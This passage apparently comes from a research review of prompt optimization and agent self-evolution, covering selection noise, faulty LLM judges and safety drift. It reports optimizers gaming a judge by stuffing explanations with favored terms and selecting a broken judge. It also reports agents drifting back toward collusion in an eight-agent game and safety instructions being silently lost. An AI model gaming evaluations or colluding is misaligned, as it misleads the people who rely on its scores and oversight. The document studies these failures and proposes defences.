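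The improvements also depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues switched to a wordier model on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, the agent's notes outgrew the available space. The agent's pass rate was 51.6% at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 68.5% for the search without the file.

In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent analyzes a fixed set of records once and writes new instructions, which the system adopts without comparing scores. With the same data, this method beat GEPA on three of four benchmarks.

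### What selection noise could do to safety

All these experiments measured accuracy or task success, but useless changes could weaken safeguards without changing accuracy. In ZayxShawn's second experiment, greedy acceptance made about 13 changes per run to the largest model's instructions. None improved accuracy, and they caused no overall loss. If each change had a 2% chance of dropping an instruction to ask before deleting files, the chance of losing that instruction during a run would be about 23%, and an accuracy test would not detect that it was missing.

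An experimenter could test whether selection noise causes harm by varying the size of MIPROv2's validation set and counting unsafe actions on held-out tasks. MIPROv2 suits this test because it drew nearly the same pool of instructions whatever the size of the set. If selection noise does cause harm, larger sets should lead to fewer unsafe actions.

### When the judge is wrong

The harms observed so far have other causes. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes failures in systems that rewrote instructions for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment, often with a language model as the judge. In one case, an agreement that lacked required tax clauses was labeled compliant because of a data error. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the optimizer treated this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

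In another case, an edit replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the software gave every item a default score of 3. These scores happened to be closer to the human ratings, so the system selected the broken version. An optimizer also raised an agent's score for reasoning from 23% to 80% by filling its explanations with the judge's preferred terms, but the agent did not get better at finding defects.

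These errors affect only certain candidates, but unlike each candidate's own error in Hu and Tang's model, they do not shrink as the selection set grows. Fresh items scored by the same faulty judge would show the same false gain. Wahi instead adds mechanical checks that can overrule the judge, and test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score signals cheating. Over about 50 rounds of changes, the checks logged 13 rejections or reversals. The test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, and most results come from single runs, so Wahi's report shows that such failures happen but not how often.

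### Drift without selection

An agent can also drift from its training without comparing candidates. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then let them build up a history of easy problems. Using the tool took more resources than answering directly, so answering directly was usually the better choice on those problems. After five rounds, one model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%.

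Han and colleagues also studied a game in which eight agents could collude for a higher reward. Training had lowered the initial rate of collusion, but the rate rose again over three rounds when collusion easily succeeded. In both experiments, the agents followed real rewards that favored the wrong habit, so accurate value estimates would not have prevented the behavior. Neither experiment involved picking the highest of several noisy scores.

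*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports declines in safety after agents changed their own training, memory, tools or workflows. Training on self-generated data made a model less safe even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how memory could also make an agent less safe, as the agent stores interactions that received good feedback and later uses them to guide its decisions on similar tasks. Selection by score may contribute to these declines, but neither work separates lucky scores from scores that reward the wrong behavior.

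Some apparent drift is measurement noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer to each. The model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain it for six others. An apparent 10-point drop in a self-trained model's refusals also came from using too small a test. But self-training also caused real losses. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, with many answers to each, trained models lost the ability to reliably solve 88 to 106 problems, compared with about 8 for an unchanged model.
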